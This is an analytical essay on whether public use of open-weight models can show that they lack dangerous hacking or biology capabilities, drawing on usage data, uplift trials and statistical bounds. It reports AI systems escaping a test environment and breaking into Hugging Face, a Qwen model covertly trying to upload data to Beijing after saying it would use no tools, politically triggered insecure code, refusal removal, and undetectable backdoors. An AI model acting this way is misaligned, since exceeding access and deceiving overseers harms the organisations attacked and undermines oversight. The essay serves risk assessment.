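*State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of OpenRouter, analysed over 100 trillion tokens. Roleplay, which includes storytelling, games and sexual content, made up about 52% of the tokens that open models handled in mid-2025, and programming another 15–20%. Among Chinese open models alone, roleplay made up about a third, and programming and technology together 39%. Use has since shifted further towards code. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts programming at half of classified tokens on OpenRouter as a whole, and technology at a fifth.

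Aubakirova and colleagues list no category for a hazardous field. Their classifier would probably put an attempt to write an exploit under programming, along with millions of requests to fix a web page, so the programming share is a very loose upper limit on hacking attempts. A question about growing a virus might count as education or go into the category for everything else, which the study mostly leaves out. The study therefore gives no basis for estimating how many people test a model's ability in biology.

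The way OpenRouter assigned these labels makes rare and secretive requests even harder to find. It classified about 0.25% of prompts, all from customers who had agreed to share their data in return for a discount. People planning a crime would presumably not agree to that. The classifier read at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, or roughly 250 tokens, which would be 0.3% of an average agentic request in October 2026. Those opening characters are often standard instructions from the agent's developer.

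A rough count of dangerous requests exists for ChatGPT, a hosted model. Pearl (2026), *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation into these requests. Hundreds of people around the world are known to have asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons in the summer of 2025, and OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the queries concerned poisons. ChatGPT had several hundred million weekly users at the time, so on the order of one user per million is known to have made such a request.

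At that rate, ten million users of an open model would include about ten such people, a hundredth of the number in the illustrative calculation. The true rate for an open model could easily be higher, because OpenAI can't have caught everyone and people who want to avoid detection have good reason to choose a model they can run themselves. But most of the people asking presumably had neither the training to judge an answer nor the means to act on it, so few of them would count as having made a qualified attempt.

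### Refusals removed in a day

The public finds some things out quickly. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-27B on Friday, 14 August 2026. EnGenious' *Qwen 3.8 Launched Friday. By Monday, It Had No Guardrails Left* (2026) reports that someone uploaded a version with the refusals removed on Saturday, and that a version for use on people's own computers appeared on Sunday. By Monday, people had downloaded Saturday's version 4,285 times. EnGenious sells AI audits and so has an interest in alarming its readers, but its account is consistent with the thousands of models with their refusals removed that are already on Hugging Face.

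The argument from public use is about as strong as it can be when the test is removing a model's refusals. Plenty of people want a model without refusals and know how to make one at little cost. They can check the result in minutes by asking questions the original would not answer, and they gain a following by publishing it. If nobody had succeeded after a month, an assessor could fairly have concluded that this model's refusals were unusually hard to remove.

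A dangerous capability is harder to recognize than a refusal, because seeing that a model has answered is much easier than knowing whether the answer is right. The people who downloaded the modified version are still a better starting point than all of the model's users, since they presumably want something that the original refuses to do. Most of them may well want uncensored fiction, given how much people use open models for roleplay.

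### An estimate for one model

Suppose a large open model has eight million downloads, about as many as GLM-5 had in May. The fractions below are guesses, and an assessor should replace each with a range. If one download in fifty represents a separate person or team that ran the model, then 160,000 people or teams ran it.

For hacking, suppose that one in a hundred of the 160,000 users tried to find or exploit software flaws, and that one in ten of those had the necessary skill, harness and budget. That makes 160 qualified attempts. For biology, suppose that one in 10,000 tried to get help with something dangerous, and that one in twenty of those had the training and laboratory to carry it out. The expected number of qualified attempts is 0.8, and there is a 45% chance that nobody qualified has tried. The same eight million downloads could therefore include a reasonable test of hacking capability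 but no test of biological capability.

The chance that an attempt would succeed also depends on how well people use the model. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat internet-only experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. Yet the models often did better alone than novices did with their help. If people who have hours to work on a set problem don't get a model's best performance, casual users won't either. An assessor should therefore not treat a layperson's failed attempt as a fair test of the model.

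### Recognising a success

A user can test an exploit by running it, though the test takes longer if the exploit works only one time in twenty. A layperson has no such test for a list of chemical steps, which may look just as convincing when it is wrong.

This evidently happened with the ChatGPT conversations. The users got patient instructions pitched at a high-school level. Biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some of them "deadly accurate", as the Wall Street Journal put it in a passage Pearl quotes. OpenAI banned the users but, according to the newspaper, did not notify the authorities. The company says it refers credible threats to the police. The public learned of this about a year later, when current and former employees and outside advisers talked to a reporter. The experts could review the conversations only because OpenAI had records of them. If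 the same people had used a downloaded model, probably no one else would have learned of its accurate answers, and the users themselves might not have known that the answers were accurate.

Pearl still doubts that such answers add much harm, and suggests that reliable books are probably more dangerous for now. Laboratory work also takes more than correct instructions. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much models help with the rest. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers off. The other 76 had the internet without language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants could attend 39 four-hour laboratory sessions, working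 alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models did (5.2%) and five without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models succeeded somewhat more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. It also got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

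The experiment was careful, but it leaves a good deal open because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A null result would therefore occur 64% of the time if models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they made no difference. By the previous section's arithmetic, such a result reduces the odds of a doubling, relative to no effect, by only about a third. It is stronger evidence against a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and today's are considerably more capable.

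Public use is a weaker test than this study. The participants were paid, had materials and equipment at hand, and could submit samples for blinded staff to assess, in some cases by DNA sequencing. Amateurs at home would have less of all this, and many could not tell whether they had succeeded. Even a few successes would not show that a model made the difference, because five people in the study completed the central tasks without any language model. Showing that would require a comparison group, which a lone hobbyist does not have.

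### Who would make it public

Publicising a discovery brings the greatest rewards in hacking. Security researchers build reputations by showing what a new model can do. In a 2026 review of AI-related cyber incidents, Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, reports that a researcher used Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to find new vulnerabilities soon after the model's release. Criminals and states have the opposite incentive, since an exploit loses much of its value once the target knows about it. The public learns of their successes when investigators catch them. In May 2026 Google's threat analysts identified an attacker with a previously unknown exploit that they believe AI had helped to develop, and two months later the security firm Sysdig described a ransomware attack that an AI agent had carried out from start to finish.

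An investigator can't tell from an exploit which model wrote it, and if the attacker ran downloaded weights, there are no provider logs to search. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports on misuse they have found among their own customers, but nobody can compile such a report for people who run downloaded weights. Closed models may therefore appear more often in published cases because their providers keep records, rather than because criminals prefer them.

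Logs can reveal successes that nobody noticed at the time. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they stayed for about two and a half days. Anthropic then reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation. If a leading developer can overlook such successes for months in its own tests, people with less skill and no interest in reporting them will overlook or conceal more. No one could later conduct such a review across all users of an open model.

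Legitimate work can be just as hard for outsiders to see. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in, hosted models refused its requests to analyse the attack, so its staff ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on their own machines. Outsiders know about this expert security work only because Hugging Face told them.

In biology, even well-meaning people may not report a dangerous capability publicly. Publishing a working recipe would help attackers, so a researcher who found that a model could provide one might tell the developer or a government instead. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts consider the risks and authorise publication of their trial, even though it used a harmless virus and found no significant effect on its main measure. This caution is sensible, but it applies to nearly everyone competent to recognise a success, so it raises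 u, the probability of a shared failure.

The ratings below cover each link from use to public report. They are judgements based on the evidence above, and they assume a popular open model whose refusals people have removed.

| Link | Factual knowledge, such as how to make a poison | Long computer tasks, such as building an exploit | Laboratory help, such as producing a virus |
|---|---|---|---|
| People try the task | Moderate: anyone can ask, but known askers were about one per million ChatGPT users | Strong: programming dominates use, and security researchers test new models | Weak: few people have a reason to try |
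| Those who try are qualified | Moderate: asking is easy, but laypeople may not know what to ask | Moderate: skill and a good harness are less common than access | Very weak: they need training, materials and a laboratory |
| A qualified attempt succeeds if the model is capable | Strong: a few good answers are enough | Moderate: success may take many attempts, a better harness or further training | Weak: only 4 of 77 novices completed the central tasks in Hong and colleagues' trial |
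| Someone recognises the success | Weak: experts had to judge ChatGPT's answers | Strong: running the exploit usually settles it | Weak: it takes laboratory tests, and a comparison group to credit the model |
| The success becomes public | Weak: experts avoid spreading recipes, and users keep quiet | Moderate: researchers gain credit, while criminals and states hide their successes | Very weak: secrecy and caution affect nearly everyone involved |
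| Value of months of silence | Low | Moderate, and higher for tasks that many researchers attempt | Close to none |

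## Bounds on a capability nobody has shown

Suppose people have made n qualified attempts to use an open model for one specific task, such as building a working exploit for a current web browser, and nobody has reported a success. The model may still succeed occasionally, but we can calculate the highest success rate at which n failures in a row remain plausible.

### The rule of three

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, we set this probability to 5%:

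(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, n trials without the event would have had less than a 5% chance. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for any n above 30. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a disaster can exclude only disaster rates above about 6%.

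A thousand failed attempts therefore put the upper limit at 0.3% per attempt. At that rate, an adversary who makes another thousand attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success, because we chose the rate at which a thousand straight failures have a 5% chance. A hundred attempts would give a 26% chance, and about 230 would give a 50% chance. At the OpenRouter prices in the previous section, a thousand long agentic conversations cost roughly $1,200.

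We can also reverse the calculation to find how many failures would be reassuring. For an adversary's chance of success over M attempts to stay below 5%, p has to be below about 0.05/M. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 60 × M failed attempts. For an adversary who can make 1,000 attempts, the public would need about 60,000 qualified failures.

The 95% chance of success is a worst case, and an assessor should not use it as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can harm later predictions and decisions. It recommends a Bayesian calculation that uses whatever the analyst knows about the rate, because priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting results.

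The conflict can be large. Suppose, as before, that the model has a 20% chance of having the capability, and leave shared failures aside. We also need a prior for how often an attempt succeeds if the model has the capability. If we treat every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a thousand failures reduce the 20% to 0.025%, because most of those rates would have produced hundreds of successes. If we instead treat each factor of ten between one in a million and one as equally likely, the same thousand failures reduce the 20% only to about 10%, and the chance that a further thousand attempts produce a success is about 1%.

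The second prior seems more realistic to me for a difficult task, because we have little reason to think that a model that can do the task at all will probably succeed more than one time in ten. But the choice of prior changes the answer by a factor of 400, so an assessor has to state which one they used.

### What the thousand attempts have to be

The rule of three assumes that every success would have become public and the attempts were independent. Neither assumption is likely to hold for strangers working on their own computers. The table gives the limit when one of them fails.

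| What the assessor knows about the attempts | 95% upper limit on success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent attempts, and every success would be public | 0.3% |
| 1,000 independent attempts, and one success in ten would be public | 3% |
| 50 teams made 20 attempts each, and each team's attempts succeed or fail together | 5.8% |
| All 1,000 attempts share one possible cause of failure | No limit if that cause was present |

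In the second row, the absence of public reports limits only the rate of public successes. Dividing that limit by the chance that a success becomes public gives the limit on the rate of all successes. The earlier calculation of λ used one in ten for this chance. At a success rate of 3%, an adversary needs only about a hundred attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

The situation in the third row is probably very common. A team that runs the same harness on the same target twenty times learns how much chance affects its results, but very little about whether another harness would work.

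The earlier estimate for a model with eight million downloads included 160 qualified hacking attempts. If all were independent and any success would have become public, the upper limit on the success rate would be 1.9%. For biology, the estimate was 0.8 attempts, which sets no limit. Even one properly conducted attempt that failed would rule out only success rates above 95%.

Attempts also differ in their chances of success. The rule still limits the average chance, but an adversary's may be well above average. Suppose 990 of the thousand attempts used a harness that could never work, and ten used one that succeeds a quarter of the time. There is still about a 6% chance that every attempt fails. Someone who then uses the better harness needs only about ten tries for a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

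### Why aircraft makers cannot rely on testing alone

Reliability engineers have long had to decide what they can infer about software from failure-free use. Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say this requirement directly prompted their work on the subject two decades earlier. With hours in place of attempts, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/T on the failure rate after T hours without a failure. Demonstrating a limit of one failure per billion hours would therefore take three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one copy of the software or 342 years for a thousand copies running continuously.

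Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods cannot measure reliability at this level because they would require far too much testing. They also examined two ways around the problem. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults, but they need too much testing too. The other approach is to have separate teams write versions of the same program, then take a vote among the outputs. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independently of the others, simultaneous failures should be extremely rare. But in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no practical experiment can establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for independence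 are too weak to justify treating it as an axiom. Programmers who work separately can still make mistakes on the same difficult case, just as people who probe a model separately can all lack the same tool.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. If an engineer starts with no particular knowledge and a system then runs for T hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running for another T hours without failing. They also considered growth models, structural models and informal arguments from good engineering practice. Combining these kinds of evidence supports a stronger claim than any one of them does, but still falls far short of showing a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours.

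The comparison makes the argument from public use look a little weaker than it is. An assessor of a language model seldom needs a limit of one in a billion per attempt, since few adversaries can make a billion attempts. For a computer task costing a dollar a try, the relevant limits are between one in a thousand and one in a million, and a very active community of security researchers might establish the higher limits in that range. For a task that takes weeks in a laboratory, an adversary might manage ten attempts. A limit of half a per cent would then be enough, but establishing it would take 600 qualified failures, which no amateur community will produce.

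### Faults that users remove and abilities that stay

Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield, two reliability researchers, found a more encouraging result for software that its makers repair. Suppose that a program contains k faults and that its makers remove each fault the first time it causes a failure. A fault that causes failures at a rate r per hour is still present after T hours of use with probability e^(−rT), so it adds r·e^(−rT) to the expected failure rate. The derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT)e^(−rT), which is zero at r = 1/T, so no fault can add more than 1/(eT). Adding up all k faults gives

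expected failure rate after T hours ≤ k/(eT).

The bound holds however often each fault causes failures. Frequent faults add little because users will almost certainly have encountered them already, and very rare faults add little because they seldom cause failures. Faults that appear about once in the time observed add the most. With ten faults and 1,000 hours of use, the limit is 0.0037 failures an hour, or one every 272 hours. Even with a single fault, it would take about 42,000 years of use to lower the limit to one failure in a billion hours.

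When someone discovers a fault in a released model, nobody can remove it from the published weights. If a user shows that the model can write a kind of exploit, the developer can train the next version differently, but the published weights keep the ability, and other people can copy the method. After discovery, the ability still contributes r to the total rate of dangerous successes, and its contribution probably rises. There is therefore no reason to expect the total rate to fall as public use accumulates.

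If a model has k dangerous capabilities and each would produce public demonstrations at a steady rate, then after T months of public use, the expected rate at which people first demonstrate a new one is at most k/(eT). With five such capabilities and six months of use, the limit is about 0.3 a month, or roughly one surprise every three months. Surprises become rarer as use continues, even though the model is no safer. To calculate the limit, the assessor also has to know k, which requires estimating across many kinds of capability.

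The calculation also assumes constant rates, which is again a safer assumption for conventional software, such as the code in a braking system, than for a model. A new prompt or a better harness may take a model from almost never completing a task to completing it fairly often, even after years of low success rates with no sign of the change.

### Proven in use

Industrial safety rules have a formal version of the argument from public use. Under IEC 61508, the main international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a manufacturer can argue that a component is "proven in use", meaning that its service history supports its use in a new system. A simple valve controller that has run for years in many factories may qualify even if its manufacturer didn't follow the standard's development procedures.

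The argument must cover a specific version of the component with a clearly restricted function. The manufacturer must document how long the component has operated and under what conditions, and show that the new conditions are close enough to the old ones. Users must have been able to detect failures and have reported them. If anyone changes the component, the old history no longer covers the changed part without further analysis.

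Published weights meet one of these conditions unusually well, since every copy is identical. They meet the others poorly. A general-purpose model has no restricted function, and the system people use also includes a harness, tools and often some fine-tuning, all of which vary from user to user. No one records how many hours downloaded copies run. Reporting is perhaps the worst match, since a factory owner whose controller fails wants the manufacturer to know, while people who get a dangerous result from a model often have reason to keep quiet.

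The standard describes limits to statistical evidence even where such histories exist. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at the strictest of its four safety levels, but also states that demonstrating very high reliability this way is very difficult.

Similarity of use is probably the hardest of the conditions for models to meet. Engineers choose test inputs to match a system's operational profile, which is how often each kind of demand occurs in use. Public use of a model follows the public's profile, which differs from an adversary's. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo work out what limit an engineer can still claim when the test profile differs from the operational profile.

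The limit weakens quickly if the public has rarely tried the tasks an adversary plans to attempt. Suppose the public has made a thousand attempts at exploits, all failures, but only ten concerned industrial control systems, and an adversary plans to spend half of a campaign on such systems. Ten failures in ten attempts rule out only success rates above 26%. In the worst case, the model succeeds 26% of the time on these systems and never on the other tasks, so the adversary's overall success rate is 13%, about forty times the 0.3% limit calculated from all thousand attempts. If nobody had tried an industrial system, the limit would be 50%, since the model might succeed at every one.

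The assessor can count attempts separately for each kind of target to see where the evidence is weak. These counts still don't cover tasks that future users might try but nobody has thought of yet.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from near misses

The rule of three uses only whether each attempt succeeded. If two models have each been tried the same number of times without giving a dangerous answer, the rule gives the same upper bound for both, even if one would give such an answer one time in fifty and the other almost never. A tester who can measure how close each attempt came to success has more information.

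*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how a model will behave over many thousands of queries from a test of a few hundred. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal nine hundred times and a harmful answer once. The paper calls a query's chance of producing a given behaviour its elicitation probability. Many queries that seem never to produce the behaviour have a small elicitation probability above zero. In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities.

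The method goes as follows.

1. Collect m test queries from the same source that will supply the later ones.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p. The quick way is to give the model a particular harmful answer and calculate the probability that it would produce that exact text. The slower way is to sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour.
3. Convert p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and spreads out very small probabilities.
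4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line. The best of n queries should be at about S = 1/n, so its score is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back to a probability with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a sample follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, whose upper tail is close to straight on this scale.

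A straight line means that the logarithm of p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of a thousand queries, the best query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the best in the thousand has 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third for each further tenfold increase gives forecasts of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, for the best query in 10,000, 1.7% for the best in 100,000, and 6.5% for the best in a million, even though no query in the test had more than a one-in-10,000 chance of eliciting the behavior.

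Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer shows the behaviour when the model answers each query once. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to produce the behaviour. If each of half a million queries had a one in 100,000 chance of producing it, at least one almost certainly would.

Their main experiment was about instructions for making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to help with anything wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and the researchers measured how four Claude models responded. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the probability that the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, the misuse forecasts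 were that close 86% of the time.

The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line fitted to the top ten. For a safety test, that difference may matter more than the average error, because an underestimate gives false reassurance.

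In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted an answer as useful if it contained a keyword specific to the substance. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether some query would work more than half the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown, but a model's choice between two options may not match what it does on an open task.

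Anyone who has a model's weights can calculate the probability of any given text, which providers of hosted models often don't allow. Independent testers could therefore apply the quick method to open models without anyone's permission. They would look for near misses, which almost never appear in public reports. A handful of competent testers might learn more this way than from the fact that a million users have reported nothing.

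The method fits some dangerous capabilities much better than others. Jones and colleagues mostly measured whether a model would give an answer it had been trained to withhold, and users of open models can remove refusals anyway. The quick method also requires the tester to know the harmful answer in advance, which is possible for an established recipe but not for an exploit that nobody has written. To test for an exploit, the tester has to run the whole task repeatedly. If the model succeeds too rarely to do so in any of those runs, the estimate is zero and the tester has nothing to extrapolate from.

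Jones and colleagues forecast no more than three orders of magnitude beyond their tests, because checking larger forecasts would have cost too much. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Real adversaries change their approach when something fails, so the forecast, like a service history, may not hold when the operational profile changes.

### Two findings that took someone to look

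Two reports about Chinese open models show what ordinary use can miss. Both concern unwanted behaviour rather than dangerous capabilities, but the obstacles to noticing each are similar.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, soon became one of the best-known open models in the world. In November the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote less secure code when prompts contained certain political terms. In the company's tests, about 19% of the programs R1 wrote without such terms had serious vulnerabilities. The figure was 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the programming task. CrowdStrike ran the open weights directly to exclude the effect of any filters on DeepSeek's own service. It suggested that the behaviour was probably an accidental result of training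 the model to follow Chinese political rules.

A user could have met this behaviour many times without discovering it. Insecure code was common with or without the political term, so no single bad program would have looked suspicious. To reliably tell a 27% rate of insecure code from a 19% rate, someone would have to check about 400 programs with the term and 400 without it for vulnerabilities. People had used R1 heavily for ten months, but hardly any would have had a reason to run that comparison.

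The other finding concerns a much rarer event. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in late August 2026. Two months later, the Canadian company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which describes a test in a sealed environment. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. The model had just written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000, and when it reran the same prompt, the model wrote a correct rule.

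If the behaviour occurs in one call in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 calls for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, by the rule of three. An average agentic conversation on OpenRouter has 112 turns, so that is about 2,700 conversations. The public had very probably passed that number long before October, since *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) puts the model's downloads at over three million. If Cohere's rate holds outside its tests, other people's copies had made the same kind of attempt, and either nobody noticed or nobody reported it. Cornelißen points out that Cohere found the incident only because it could see the blocked calls. Most users don't keep such records, let alone read them.

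The evidence is weaker than the headlines suggested. Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere sells its own models to governments and companies as an alternative to foreign ones. Cohere therefore gains when buyers distrust Qwen. *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that researchers called the experiment limited and flawed. Cohere published only one record of the event, and it ends before the result of the upload. If Cohere saw the event only once, the true rate could be anywhere from a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times that rate.

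Cohere tried to bring the behaviour out more often by giving the model the beginning of its own command and sampling hundreds of continuations. In 23% to 36% of them, the model targeted an address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Constantin adds that when Cohere added an option for saving a download, the share of continuations with a web address on the company's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. Critics cited by Cornelißen reply that a half-written network command may itself make a model more likely to produce a network address, and that the addresses included Amazon's and Microsoft's as well as Alibaba's. Nobody ran the same test on other models for comparison.

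Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training. I think the second is likelier, because a model trained in test environments on Alibaba's servers could easily have learned to store files there. The cause is secondary for an assessor. If the finding is right, more than two months of mass use and millions of downloads did not reveal behaviour that one company found when it recorded every call.

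### Behaviour planted so that nobody can find it

Accidental behaviour leaves traces that a patient tester can find, but someone who trains a model can also hide a behaviour on purpose, by making it depend on a secret feature of the input. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can plant such a backdoor so that no efficient test of the model's answers will reveal it. Without the secret, a tester cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently from an unaltered one.

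Here u is 1 for everybody who lacks the secret. The rule of three still gives a correct limit for inputs like those the public has tried, but that limit doesn't apply to inputs that carry the secret feature. For some simple kinds of machine learning, Goldwasser and her colleagues proved that the backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who examines the weights and the training data. They did not prove this for large language models, so access to the weights may still help people find backdoors in those.

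The theorem shows that such backdoors are possible, but it is not evidence that any particular model has one, and neither CrowdStrike nor Cohere found evidence of deliberate planting. Strangers who download the model cannot trigger a backdoor without the secret, so the danger comes from whoever planted it and anyone who obtained the secret from them. A backdoor also hides a response to certain inputs but not necessarily the skill behind it, which fine-tuning might still bring out.

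An assessor who takes this possibility seriously has to ask who trained the model, who supervised the training and what data they used. An outsider without the training data can answer these questions only partly.

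## Estimating how many capabilities remain unseen

The rule of three sets a limit for one named capability. To account for capabilities that nobody has thought to name, an assessor has to estimate how many kinds the public has missed. Ecologists face the same problem when they trap insects for a season and use the catch to estimate how many species the traps missed. Their main idea is that if many kinds have been found only once, the search has probably missed many others. Once a search turns up only kinds that are already familiar, it has probably found most of those it can reach.

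To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose people have published 1,000 reports of surprising, mostly harmless abilities in an open model, and an assessor sorts the reports into 60 kinds. Twenty kinds appear in one report each, ten appear in two each, and the other 30 appear in three or more.

### The chance that the next report is new

The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, the chance that the next report belongs to a kind not yet seen, is

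missing mass ≈ f1/n,

where f1 is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of reports. Here it is 20/1,000, or 2%. Han, Niles-Weed and colleagues (2025), in *Besting Good—Turing*, trace the method to a collaboration between I. J. Good and Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, which Good wrote up in 1953.

Of the 1,000 reports, 20 are of a kind that appears only once. Only those 20 would each have been new to someone who had read the other 999. The method works because the next report should be new about as often.

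The estimate is quite accurate if the reports are independent draws from a source that doesn't change. By a formula in Skorski's *Mean-Squared Accuracy of Good-Turing Estimator* (2021), the typical error in this example is about 0.6 percentage points, and it would be about 2.5 points for the least favourable source. A guarantee that holds for every source is much looser. With the one quoted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an assessor could say with 95% confidence only that the estimate is within 16 points of the truth, and would need about 257,000 reports to get within one point.

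Better formulas than Good–Turing exist, but they help only a little. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used a program to search for alternatives, and those it found had about 80% of Good–Turing's mean squared error. Errors in how people collect the reports can be far larger. If nobody publishes an ability that someone else has already published, every reported ability appears exactly once, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 100%.

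The missing mass also measures how often new kinds will appear, not how many there are or how much harm they could do. A single kind that accounted for the whole 2% would probably have appeared about 20 times already, so the 2% must be divided among several rare kinds, any of which could be trivial or catastrophic.

### A minimum number of unseen kinds

The Chao1 estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of unseen kinds, f0. It uses the kinds seen once and the kinds seen twice:

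f0 ≥ f1²/(2 × f2).

With 60 kinds seen, 20 of them once and 10 twice, at least 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 more kinds exist, for a total of at least 80.

To derive the formula, let m be the expected number of reports for a given kind. If reports arrive independently, the kind goes unreported with probability e^(−m), appears once with probability m·e^(−m), and appears twice with probability (m²/2)·e^(−m). Summing these over all kinds gives the expected values of f0, f1 and f2. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then implies that f1² is at most f0 × 2f2, with equality when every kind is equally easy to find. When some kinds are much harder to find than others, the true number of unseen kinds is higher than the formula gives.

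Historians have used Chao1 to estimate how many medieval texts have been lost, and *Saved in translation?* defends it because a reliable minimum is worth more than an inaccurate best guess. A minimum is reasonable for a historian who wants to show that much has disappeared, but the argument from public use requires a maximum, which the counts can't provide. A missing mass of 2% could consist of 20 kinds that each make up 0.1% of reports, or of 20,000 kinds that each make up 0.0001%. Chao thought it unreasonable to give a single best estimate of the total, because any missing mass could be divided among arbitrarily many species.

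Errors can inflate even the minimum. When biologists identify microbes from DNA, reading errors can look like new species, so *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* estimates the number of true singletons (species seen only once) instead of using the raw count. Reports about models would have the same problem, because a mistaken claim or an old ability under a new name can look like a kind seen once. If ten of the 20 singletons were false, the minimum would fall from 20 unseen kinds to five.

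The number of kinds that exist can also far exceed the number about to appear. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026), which tests these estimators on small samples of language-model answers, gives an example where 21 unseen meanings each have a 1% chance of appearing in any answer. Five more answers should reveal about one of them. Chao1 estimates the total, so it overestimates how many new meanings the next few answers will reveal.

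### Two teams that search the same model

Capture–recapture needs no count of repeated reports, only two separate searches. Suppose one team finds 30 kinds of ability, another finds 25, and 15 are on both lists. The second team found half of what the first team found. If it also found half of everything there is, its 25 kinds imply a total of 50:

total ≈ 30 × 25/15 = 50.

Together the teams found 40 kinds, so about 10 remain unseen. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. They mark a catch, release it, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

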